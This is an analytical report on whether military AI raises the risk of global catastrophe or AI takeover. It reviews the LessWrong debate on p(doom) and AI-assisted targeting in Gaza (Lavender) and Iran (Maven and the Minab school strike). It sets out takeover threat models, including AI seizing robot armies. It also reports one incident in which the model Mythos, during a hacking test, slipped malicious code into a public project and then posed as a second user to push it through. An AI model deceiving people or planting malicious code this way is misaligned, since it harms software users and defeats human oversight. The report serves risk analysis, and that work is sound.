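# Does military AI raise the risk of global catastrophe, or mainly the near-term harms of war?

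## What the question asks

Militarisation of AI is the growing development, purchase and use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and intelligence agencies, from office software to weapons. Few people dispute that it can do harm in war. Software can pick out the wrong target, and faster decisions leave commanders less time to stop a clash from spreading. People who study very large disasters disagree about whether military AI should change their estimates of how likely a global catastrophe or human extinction is.

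The military side of AI risk has been studied less than one might expect. Simmons-Edler (2024) observed that academics had so far worried mainly about cybersecurity, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and hypothetical rogue systems, and had paid little attention to what armed forces had already begun to deploy. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, found a similar gap among fellow specialists in global catastrophe, who mostly discussed future, more capable AI built outside the defence sector and used military history mainly for analogies.

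### What armed forces do with AI

Militaries have used automated weapons since at least the Second World War, when some torpedoes homed in on sound and needed no guidance after launch. In the late 1980s, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, an AI program that planned the transport of people and supplies. Much military AI work still goes into logistics. Maas and colleagues judge that national defence strategies, whatever their rhetoric, concentrate on easy gains such as predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it beforehand.

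In intelligence, the best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because it was collecting more drone footage, satellite imagery and intercepted signals than its analysts could make sense of. Google worked on image-processing software for it but withdrew after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over in 2019. *Mutually automated destruction* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes central systems that go further, analysing intelligence and quickly recommending targets for airstrikes. Such software is a decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. How much the person really decides depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

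An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that flies itself does not necessarily qualify. The American company Anduril began producing one, the Fury, in March 2026, but its ability to fly without a pilot does not establish who chooses its targets. Russia's Lancet drone is closer to the definition. People piloted the early versions, but later ones have autonomous targeting features, and two US officials told reporters that Russia is building Lancets that circle and pick targets for themselves. A 2017 survey that Maas and colleagues cite had already counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

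Cyber operations use AI to find weaknesses in computer networks, either to repair or to exploit them. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically deploying AI-enabled cyber weapons for attack, though that may have changed since. They also list early warning among the commonly named military uses of AI, which can help interpret the radar and satellite data that would reveal an incoming missile. Few states appeared interested in letting a machine order a nuclear launch. In 2024 China and the United States made a nonbinding pledge to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the pledge does not rule out AI in the warning systems that inform that decision. Russia has made no such commitment.

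Spending on military AI has grown. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole market was worth $6.3 billion in 2020, and a projection of $11.6 billion for 2025. In the budget that the Indian Express article describes, the Pentagon alone requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. These figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because "autonomous systems" and "military AI" are different categories.

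### How large a harm has to be

Near-term harm is harm that current systems already cause or could cause within a few years, such as a strike on the wrong house. The term doesn't specify how large the harm is, and the literature has competing thresholds for size.

Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across several regions of the world within minutes to several years. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, had earlier set a threshold that Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Bostrom and Ćirković also thought that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, which leaves the cases between those two death tolls unclear. This hardly matters for most subjects in the field, because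 the disasters in question would kill hundreds of millions. But a plausible attack with weapons might kill several hundred thousand people or a few million, so whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. Maas and colleagues therefore chose a number between 10,000 and 10 million, while granting that any number is open to challenge.

Three examples show what the definition includes and excludes. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, a combined toll well short of a million. The American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone, which passes every threshold. A war that killed two million people inside one country would not meet Maas and colleagues' geographic criterion.

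Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second half of this definition can cover an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the people responsible for controlling them, even if most of humanity survives. The definition may exclude a nuclear war. Maas and colleagues report analyses in which humanity survives a war that kills more than 90 per cent of the population, but critics reply that the survivors might still die out slowly, or rebuild a society with much worse prospects.

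Bostrom argues that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of nearly everyone. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills all of it. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends a history that could run for another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, or 100 million.

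On that reasoning, even a tiny effect of military AI on existential risk would outweigh all the deaths it causes on battlefields. This conclusion depends on assuming that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live or whether they exist yet. Someone who rejects that assumption can still care about extinction, but has no reason to let tiny changes in its probability outweigh everything else.

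### Near-term and catastrophic at once

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show why the subject should not be divided into near-term harms and long-term risks. Researchers use these two labels without separating four different matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Military AI falls under both labels in the literature the paper reviews, with autonomous weapons among the examples of near-term issues and the effects of advanced AI on international security among the long-term ones.

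Suppose a nuclear war begins next year after an AI system misreads radar data. Engineers can already build such a system, and the deaths follow within hours or months, so the harm is near-term. It is also a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds above. But it would not normally count toward p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People who give a figure usually have in mind AI systems that act against human control, not a war that people start on bad information and that most of humanity survives. The figures are also imprecise because they often lack a date or a definition of doom.

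The same news can justify changing one risk estimate but not another. If an analyst learns that a nuclear state has put an unreliable AI tool into its early-warning centre, she should raise her estimate of the chance that some disaster kills a million people in the next decade. Her estimate of existential risk from all causes might rise by less if she thinks humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. Her p(doom) could stay the same, and some people who give such estimates say that military AI doesn't change theirs. A reader can't judge whether they are right without knowing which risk they are estimating.

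### Three senses of "matter"

Even with the number fixed, "military AI matters" can mean several things. The simplest is that a military AI system causes the catastrophe, as when its false alarm leads to a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

A weaker claim is that military AI makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Something that does this is usually called a risk factor. The standard example is war between great powers, which may not kill a million people across several regions but makes many worse events more likely. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies this idea to AI in general. It argues that effects that look near-term, including military capabilities, may become more disruptive as AI improves, and that they help determine how vulnerable society will be to the dangers of more advanced systems.

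Military AI might also matter only as evidence of how careful governments are with AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent if governments are careful and 20 per cent if they are reckless. She thinks the two equally likely, so her overall estimate is 12.5 per cent. She then sees a government rush an untested weapon into service, which she considers three times as likely if governments are reckless as if they are careful. Her probability of recklessness rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and her estimate of catastrophe rises to 16.25 per cent. The weapon itself adds nothing to the danger in this example, so cancelling it would leave the government as reckless as before and the world no safer. Two people can therefore both say that military AI raised their estimate of catastrophe and draw opposite conclusions about whether to campaign against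 it, because one sees it as a cause of the risk and the other only as evidence of it.

### Direct and indirect channels

In the direct channel, a military AI system could itself cause or trigger a catastrophe. The briefing *AI raises the stakes in wars globally* (2024) suggests that existential risk may come less from malign intent than from mistaken guidance and decisions that nobody can interpret. Maas and colleagues point to AI outside nuclear command, in electricity grids or in computers that hold relevant intelligence, where a failure could spread to the forces that depend on them.

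In the indirect channel, military rivalry changes how fast, how secretly or how carefully states and companies develop AI in general, and the catastrophe may come years later from a system with no military purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, similarly separates the two channels. It lists autonomous weapons under misuse, beside biological and cyber risks, and race dynamics separately, among accidents, indifference and problems of collective action. Secrecy could also be harmful in itself. The 2024 briefing predicts that militaries will hide any ability to switch off a misbehaving AI system, for fear that an enemy would use it against them. If so, outsiders could hardly check whether the switch works.

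There is some evidence that rivalry speeds up weapons development. After China displayed drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets at a parade in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed domestic companies to do more. Anduril started producing its drone three months ahead of schedule, which one defence official described to reporters as part of the effort to close the gap. This evidence concerns drones, however. The indirect channel matters much only if the same pressure also reaches frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and makes their testing less careful.

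Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons, questions the idea of an AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, he told The Indian Express, and "we don't talk about an electricity arms race". The comparison is fair up to a point, since most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons. But it also makes the indirect channel possible, because military pressure on a general-purpose technology can affect civilian work, though whether this happens on any scale is an empirical question.

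### Four questions for each case

An incident, an experiment and a mathematical model are hard to compare directly. Four questions put them on the same footing.

1. **What harm occurred, or what did someone show could occur?** A strike that killed people, a simulation in which a model escalated and a scenario on paper are different kinds of finding.

2. **What else must happen before a million people die?** A wrongful strike that kills fifty would have to recur 20,000 times, across several regions, or else set off a much larger war. A false warning of a nuclear attack needs fewer further steps, though each of them may be unlikely.

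3. **Does military use add anything that civilian AI would not?** Only armed forces run nuclear early-warning systems. Software that finds flaws in computer networks, on the other hand, would exist without them, so the military contribution there is at most a difference in how people use it and how fast it spreads.

4. **How strong is the evidence?** Official secrecy makes this awkward for military programmes, and a reassuring analysis may be as weak as an alarming one. Bostrom makes a useful point about small probabilities. Say an analysis puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of the disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. That does not license any frightening number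 one likes, since the chance of a flaw is itself a guess. It does mean that "very unlikely", on thin evidence, is a weaker reassurance than it sounds.

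## The argument that military AI leaves the estimate unchanged

In April 2024 a user of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who study AI risk write, asked how the military use of AI affected other readers' p(doom). The post, *How does the ever-increasing use of AI in the military*, gave several reasons for worry: companies such as Anduril and Palantir were building systems for armed forces, OpenAI had recently deleted a clause barring military use of its products, and the Israeli army was using an AI system to mark people in Gaza as targets. John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), answered, "It doesn't." The questioner asked how that could be, and other readers voted the post down. Wentworth then called the question perfectly reasonable and gave his argument.

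### What people who disagree about doom disagree about

Wentworth started from the usual debate between people with high and low estimates. His argument has five steps.

1. An AI moderately smarter than humans across the board could kill everyone easily.
2. For the great majority of final goals that such an AI might have, killing everyone would be useful, or would happen as a side effect.
3. People who think doom unlikely usually grant both points. They reply that humans will have plenty of chances to find faults in AI systems and fix them first.
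4. So the size of p(doom) depends mainly on whether people get those chances and use them well.
5. Military AI has little to do with that. It makes AI more lethal, which bears on the first two steps, and so it is "mostly relevant to things which are mostly not in doubt anyways".

Some invented numbers show why this could be right. Suppose that dangerously capable AI is coming, that humans have a 40 per cent chance of failing to correct it in time, and that an uncorrected system would have a 98 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk is 0.40 × 0.98, or 39.2 per cent. If the system could also seize a million armed drones, and these made its success certain, the risk would rise only to 40 per cent, because the system would almost certainly have succeeded without them. If military rivalry instead raised the chance of failing to correct the system from 40 to 50 per cent, the risk would rise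 to 49 per cent.

The argument therefore holds only if the second number is already close to 100 per cent and military AI does not change the first. Wentworth hedged more than his two-word answer suggests, writing "mostly" twice and limiting the claim to the medium and long term. So the argument shows at most that military AI hardly changes the estimate.

### How easily an AI could win

Holden Karnofsky makes a well-known case for the first step in *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He says a very advanced system might hack software all over the world, manipulate people, get rich, and design weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to overpower human armies. He also thinks the danger doesn't depend on such extraordinary abilities. If he is right, the number of drones that armies already own matters little. Thane Ruthenis, who answered the same LessWrong question, drew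 that conclusion explicitly. He argued that a hostile superintelligence could build its own drones and get humans to work for it in the meantime, so the effect of existing drone armies on p(doom) is "approximately a rounding error".

Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in the same exchange. He wrote that large robot armies moderately raise his p(doom) because they would make a violent takeover easier. In a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that how much intellectual work helps an AI take over is "a big source of disagreement". He thought that some routes to takeover, including one using robot forces that rival states had built against each other, would not require very superhuman abilities.

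So people who take AI takeover seriously do not all accept Wentworth's first step, at least not for every level of AI. Greenblatt agrees that a very superhuman system might quickly invent military technology, but he disagrees with Wentworth about systems closer to human ability, which might need weapons that others had already built. If robot armies let a weaker AI take over, the danger begins earlier, and people have less time to find and fix faults. Hardware would then affect what Wentworth says the estimate depends on.

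Greenblatt also gave what he called a weak reason why robot armies might help. They could make less capable AI useful for defence sooner, which would reduce the need to build very powerful systems to deal with certain threats. The size of either effect depends on how long AI stays near human level. If it passes through that stage in a few months, armies will not have time to build many robots for it to seize, but if it takes ten years, they might build millions.

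Another contributor argued that AI weapons are no extinction risk because they cannot repair themselves, copy themselves or plan far ahead. This is a fair answer to the fear that a weapon might go out of control by itself, but it doesn't cover a more capable system taking control of the weapon. Someone else pointed out that a civilian robot could pick up a gun. The questioner agreed, but thought it safer if the robot first had to find one, since every obstacle helps. How much it helps again depends on how capable the AI is. The obstacle would barely slow a superintelligence, but a system near human level might be detected while getting past it.

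### Narrow weapons and general models

Ruthenis's second argument doesn't rely on an AI being able to win easily. He feared general systems that can do scientific research on their own, manipulate the people around them and scheme over long periods. Military AI, as far as he knew, was mostly about getting drones and missiles to fly straight, recognise camouflaged tanks and hit the right targets. He admitted that a weapon could in principle need general intelligence, because working out which targets a commander would want to hit is an open-ended problem. But building weapons would be a roundabout way to reach general intelligence, which the leading AI companies were pursuing directly.

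Ruthenis's description of what armed forces use no longer holds. According to Peter Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* (2026), by early 2026 Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, was the only frontier system known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic said its uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. These tasks are open-ended, and Claude comes from the kind of company Ruthenis contrasted with armies.

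His conclusion holds up better than the description. The Pentagon was a customer for Claude but didn't create it, and Anthropic would presumably have built a similar model for civilian buyers. Wildeford puts the contract at $200 million, but that figure is weak evidence about whether military demand speeds up frontier research. The evidence against Ruthenis would be stronger if a government paid to train a frontier model, or if military requirements changed what companies train their models to do. Anthropic has made custom models for national security customers, which is a small step in that direction.

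Military use might also change a model's character. The questioner feared that armies would train AI to kill without the moral limits that companies try to build into civilian models. If such training made a general model more willing to harm people in other settings, military AI would directly affect whether AI systems are safe, and Wentworth's argument would not cover that effect. One respondent replied that armed forces have no use for a system that reads too much into its orders or ignores the chain of command. The questioner answered that militaries don't always get what they want, and that someone under pressure might accept an unreliable system. Both replies are about incentives and include no evidence of what military training does to a model, so the worry remains a conjecture.

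### Whether people can correct mistakes in time

Wentworth named three open questions behind the main disagreement: how visible bad behaviour will be early on, how suddenly capabilities will rise, and whether laboratories and governments will respond usefully to the problems they see. He thought militarisation wasn't very central to any of them. His view is more plausible if militarisation means only the weapons, and less so if it includes the rivalry that leads states to buy them.

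In the August 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel about an incident that shows why secrecy might make bad behaviour harder to see. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos, another Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise and had given it internet access. The model sent a public software project a change that fixed a fault but also contained malicious code. The project's human maintainer noticed and refused it. The model then created a second account, posed as another user and insisted that the code was harmless, but the maintainer still refused the change.

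This happened in a public project, where a volunteer could recognise an attack and an outside institute reported it. A similar attempt on a classified network might have no independent witness, and the officials who found it might not be free to warn anyone else. Classification would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how developers deal with models that cheat on their tasks. Greenblatt told Patel that companies already publish too little for outsiders to judge this, even for civilian AI.

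This effect is limited, however, because millions of civilians may use the same model as an army, and their use will reveal many of its faults. Whoever the customer is, a laboratory can also look inside its own model for unwanted structures, which was another of Wentworth's examples. Secrecy would do most damage if armed forces had versions that nobody else used, or if states made the development of the most advanced models secret.

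Military AI has less to do with how suddenly AI capabilities rise, and an order for drones doesn't settle that question. Greenblatt expects that once AI systems match the best human researchers at AI research, they could produce about four or five years' worth of progress in one year. He compares five years of progress to roughly the gap between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and Mythos. The speedup would come from a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do better research. He thinks AI research suits this because developers can train models on many small research tasks with results that a computer can check. Patel had long doubted that progress could be so fast because he expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow it.

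Rivalry could still influence whether anyone slows the process down. In the 2025 interview, Greenblatt was much more hopeful if developers stop for a long time at around the point where AI can run an AI company, to give people time to study the systems. He also described a scenario he found natural, in which a careless company leads its competitors, some of them Chinese, by three to nine months. If that company paused for six months, at least some of the others could catch up. A government that regarded the lead as a military advantage would have a reason to oppose the pause, even if it bought no autonomous weapons.

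The strongest case for the indirect channel concerns Wentworth's last question, how laboratories and governments respond. In the 2026 interview, Patel suggested that society would surely stop and solve the problem once AI systems had caused large disasters, perhaps with many deaths. Greenblatt thought this might not happen. He imagined American and Chinese officials who see serious incidents and know that nobody has fixed the underlying fault, but carry on because they are in an "insane geopolitical race". In his scenario, the incidents become rarer but worse, and the arguments about what they mean are complicated, so it always seems possible to manage for a little longer.

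Greenblatt offered this as one possibility and did not put a probability on it. The race he had in mind would also be for economic power and prestige, and companies have commercial reasons to hurry whatever their governments do. Military rivalry can still add to the pressure, because officials who believe their state would lose a war if it fell behind will accept more danger to stay ahead than a company that might lose customers.

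Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the US military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons with no human in the loop. In 2026 the Pentagon refused, as *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* recounts, and the defence secretary later labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought could destroy it if the label stood. This shows that a government may punish an AI company for insisting on limits, but the limits in dispute concerned how the military used a finished model. It doesn't show that the same government would punish a company for delaying a dangerous model.

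There are also reasons to expect better responses. Greenblatt pointed out that even company leaders who care only about their own power should worry about an AI that might take it from them, and presumably generals should too. Another LessWrong contributor thought that a bad military accident could lower the risk by persuading politicians to regulate AI.

### People out of the loop

Noosphere89, a pseudonymous contributor, agreed with Wentworth that military AI doesn't affect p(doom) at all, but also made an observation in tension with that view. He wrote that military use shows strong pressure to let AI systems operate on their own, and makes it hard to believe that humans will keep making the decisions and remain accountable for them once AI becomes very useful.

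If that is also true outside the armed forces, it weakens Wentworth's argument. Correcting a system takes someone who is watching it, understands it well enough to notice a fault and has the authority to stop it. An organisation that removes this person to keep up with a faster competitor loses some of its chances to correct mistakes. Laboratories could face the same choice when AI systems do most of their research and human review becomes the slowest part of the work.

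Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects something similar in war. He told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that competition for speed would eventually push humans out of the loop. But he thinks this will take decades, and notes that people still control most drones remotely. If AI itself advances as fast as Greenblatt expects, the decisive years could be over before armies take humans out of the loop. Noosphere89's observation would then matter mainly as a clue to how companies and governments will behave under similar pressure.

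### Evidence of risk and levers on risk

In his 2024 answer, Greenblatt said he thought that AI for choosing targets has little direct effect on p(doom), particularly if the systems are narrow. He considered it some evidence of higher risk, "but not in a way where intervening on the variable would reduce doom".

A ban on such software would leave the same careless government in charge. It might save many civilians, which is reason enough to want it, but on this view it wouldn't reduce extinction risk.

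The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Greenblatt also wrote that military uses might set problematic precedents, which could themselves add to the later risk. Officials who have grown used to human approval that means very little could set up the same arrangement for AI systems that run power grids or do AI research. In that case the ban would reduce the later risk somewhat by keeping the habit from forming, though by how much is a guess. Robot armies affect the risk more directly on Greenblatt's account, because an AI could seize them only if someone had built them.

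Someone who assumed years ago that states would put AI into weapons as fast as they could has already included this in her p(doom), so the latest contract or drone gives her no reason to change it. She might still believe that military rivalry causes a good part of the risk. So even if someone truthfully says "It doesn't affect my estimate," that doesn't show that military AI is harmless. Wentworth made the stronger claim that the subject has little bearing on the open questions, and that claim needs separate support.

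If rivalry does its damage mainly through how governments and laboratories respond to danger, the way to limit that damage is to change the rules that shape their responses. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, recommend laws restricting military activities that the public finds unacceptable, such as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. They also recommend stronger legal protections around government procurement, so that officials could not so easily force a company to allow unsafe uses of its products. The restrictions mostly address near-term harm. The procurement protections could also reduce the risk of a later catastrophe, provided that they cover a company that holds back a model because its tests went badly, as well as one that objects to a particular use.

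## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The strongest evidence that military AI is mainly a near-term problem comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In both wars, software helped people choose what to bomb, but people formally approved the strikes, so the software counts as decision support and the weapons were not autonomous. The dispute is about how meaningful that approval was.

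### From data to a target list

A system that recommends people as targets works roughly as follows.

1. An army collects data on a population, such as phone records, photographs, addresses and contacts.
2. Officers give the software examples of known militants, and it learns which features they share.
3. The software scores everyone else by how closely they match.
4. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.
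5. An analyst checks the recommendation. Other staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and choose a weapon.
6. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

Officers shape the target list before the analyst's review and the commander's approval, the two steps people usually mean by the human check. They do this by choosing the examples the system learns from and the threshold for listing someone. Poor examples can do a lot of damage. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites a review of a system that Israel had used two years earlier. The system had plenty of data on targets but lacked data on what analysts had examined and rejected, because the army hadn't kept it. It therefore had little chance to learn to recognize cases that look suspicious but are harmless.

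### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes an Israeli system of this kind, drawing on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists features that could raise such a score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

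In earlier wars, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior and officers had built a case against each one. In October 2023 it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, which left too many people to investigate individually. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

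One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. He checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to the target's voice, because the military wing has no women. This check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not the wrong man. The officers said the men marked by mistake included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

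Two of them also said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, when it had previously permitted none at that rank. On several occasions it permitted more than 100 for a senior commander. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20.

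The 10 per cent error rate came from a sample checked at one threshold, which makes it a poor guide to lists drawn up at another. The man who described the 20-second check said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, because their superiors shouted at them for more. If the 10 per cent rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, or only about 0.16 per cent of the Gazans who were not militants. If a lower threshold had raised that share to 1 per cent, it would have wrongly marked more than 22,000. The sample also tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and one source complained that the training data had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers, which would make the system look more accurate than it was.

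The Israeli military rejected this account. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. But according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military had acknowledged the previous November that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

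The war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts could be partly true. The military described what the tools were for and how the procedure should work, while the officers described what people did with them. Elliott notes that Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time, which would give each lawyer 17 minutes per target. He finds careful review at that pace implausible. A former military lawyer named Cox replied under the article that lawyers don't have to review every target, and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily.

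Those 100 hours ended more than a week before the army, according to the officers, gave general approval for Lavender's lists. Other software may have helped by then, including the Gospel, which marks buildings where militants supposedly operate. Still, the order of events suggests that the demand for targets came first and Lavender then let the army keep meeting it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

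In the Iran war, the United States used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, such as radar signals, drone imagery and intercepted communications, into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and choose a unit and munition for each. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude had been part of the system since late 2024.

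According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven is used between the first intelligence inputs and later human review. Staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, close to the Israeli rate at the start of the Gaza war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

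On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Most other reports give a death toll between 170 and 180, close to what Iranian officials claimed.

The outdated target data is the best-established part of the story. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, a fence separating the school from the compound went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American records still classified the building as military.

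An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. Commanders never saw it because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the record.

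It is less clear whether AI contributed, partly because it could have done so by creating the error or by passing it on. Nobody has shown that AI created the error, since the wrong label was years old, but Maven seems to have passed it on. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

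The same officials made the stronger claim that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the campaign, relied too much on the AI in Maven. They apparently expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. These statements can be reconciled, because the software could have worked as designed while staff trusted it to do something it wasn't built to do.

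Other checks were missing too. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site, although it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. Commanders can also ask for a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but the Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether anyone did so here. With this many failures at once, outsiders can't tell whether the missiles would have hit the school without Maven.

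The official findings remain unpublished. In early March, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation later that month. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, officials were saying that the main report had been nearly complete for several months. United Nations investigators had meanwhile found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

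In October, sources told reporters that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. On 22 November the Russian site 72news.ru (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been named. So the claim that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike still depends on unnamed officials' descriptions of a report the public can't read.

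### Whether AI can make strikes more precise

Supporters of AI targeting make a reasonable case that it can save civilians. Software can compare more sources than an analyst has time to read. Some targeting experts suggest that automatically checking targets against a public service such as Google Maps could flag a site like the Minab school for human review. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

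One of the Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that he trusted statistics far more than he trusted a soldier who was grieving for a friend. Cox likewise argued that current technology can improve targeting and so reduce the risk to civilians.

There is little evidence for these claims. Cox gave no figures, and the person who described the new Maven function didn't say how many errors it had caught or missed. The 90 per cent result for Lavender has no human result to compare it with, so it doesn't show whether the software was better or worse than an analyst on the same task. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make decisions much more accurate, but cites reports of reviews that lasted less than a minute.

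A fair test of AI's effect would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without it, under the same rules about acceptable deaths. The Gaza war doesn't allow this comparison because the army relaxed those rules in the same weeks that it adopted Lavender's lists. The officers also said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants, to save expensive ones. Even if the army identifies a militant correctly, dropping such a bomb on his home can still kill his family.

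An army can make more wrongful strikes even as its targeting becomes more accurate. If analysts working by hand approve 100 targets and get 10 per cent of them wrong, the army makes 10 wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets, the number rises to 50. Whether AI saves civilians therefore depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more often. In the opening weeks of both wars, they seem mostly to have struck more often.

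### The distance to a global catastrophe

These harms are grave but fall far below the threshold for a global catastrophe. It would take nearly 6,000 strikes as deadly as the one on Minab to kill a million people. According to Palestinian Health Ministry data, Israeli attacks killed about 15,000 people in Gaza in the first six weeks. That figure covers all attacks, not only those that involved Lavender. Nobody has published a reliable count of deaths that would not have happened without the software.

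The rules that the officers described would have permitted far more deaths, up to 740,000 if twenty civilians were killed for each of 37,000 targets. Abraham did a similar calculation with his sources, using 40,000 homes, and called the result genocide. Even a toll that large would not meet this report's definition of a global catastrophe, because it is below a million and all the deaths would be in one territory. The definition classifies disasters by size and geography and does not rank them morally, so a genocide can fall outside it.

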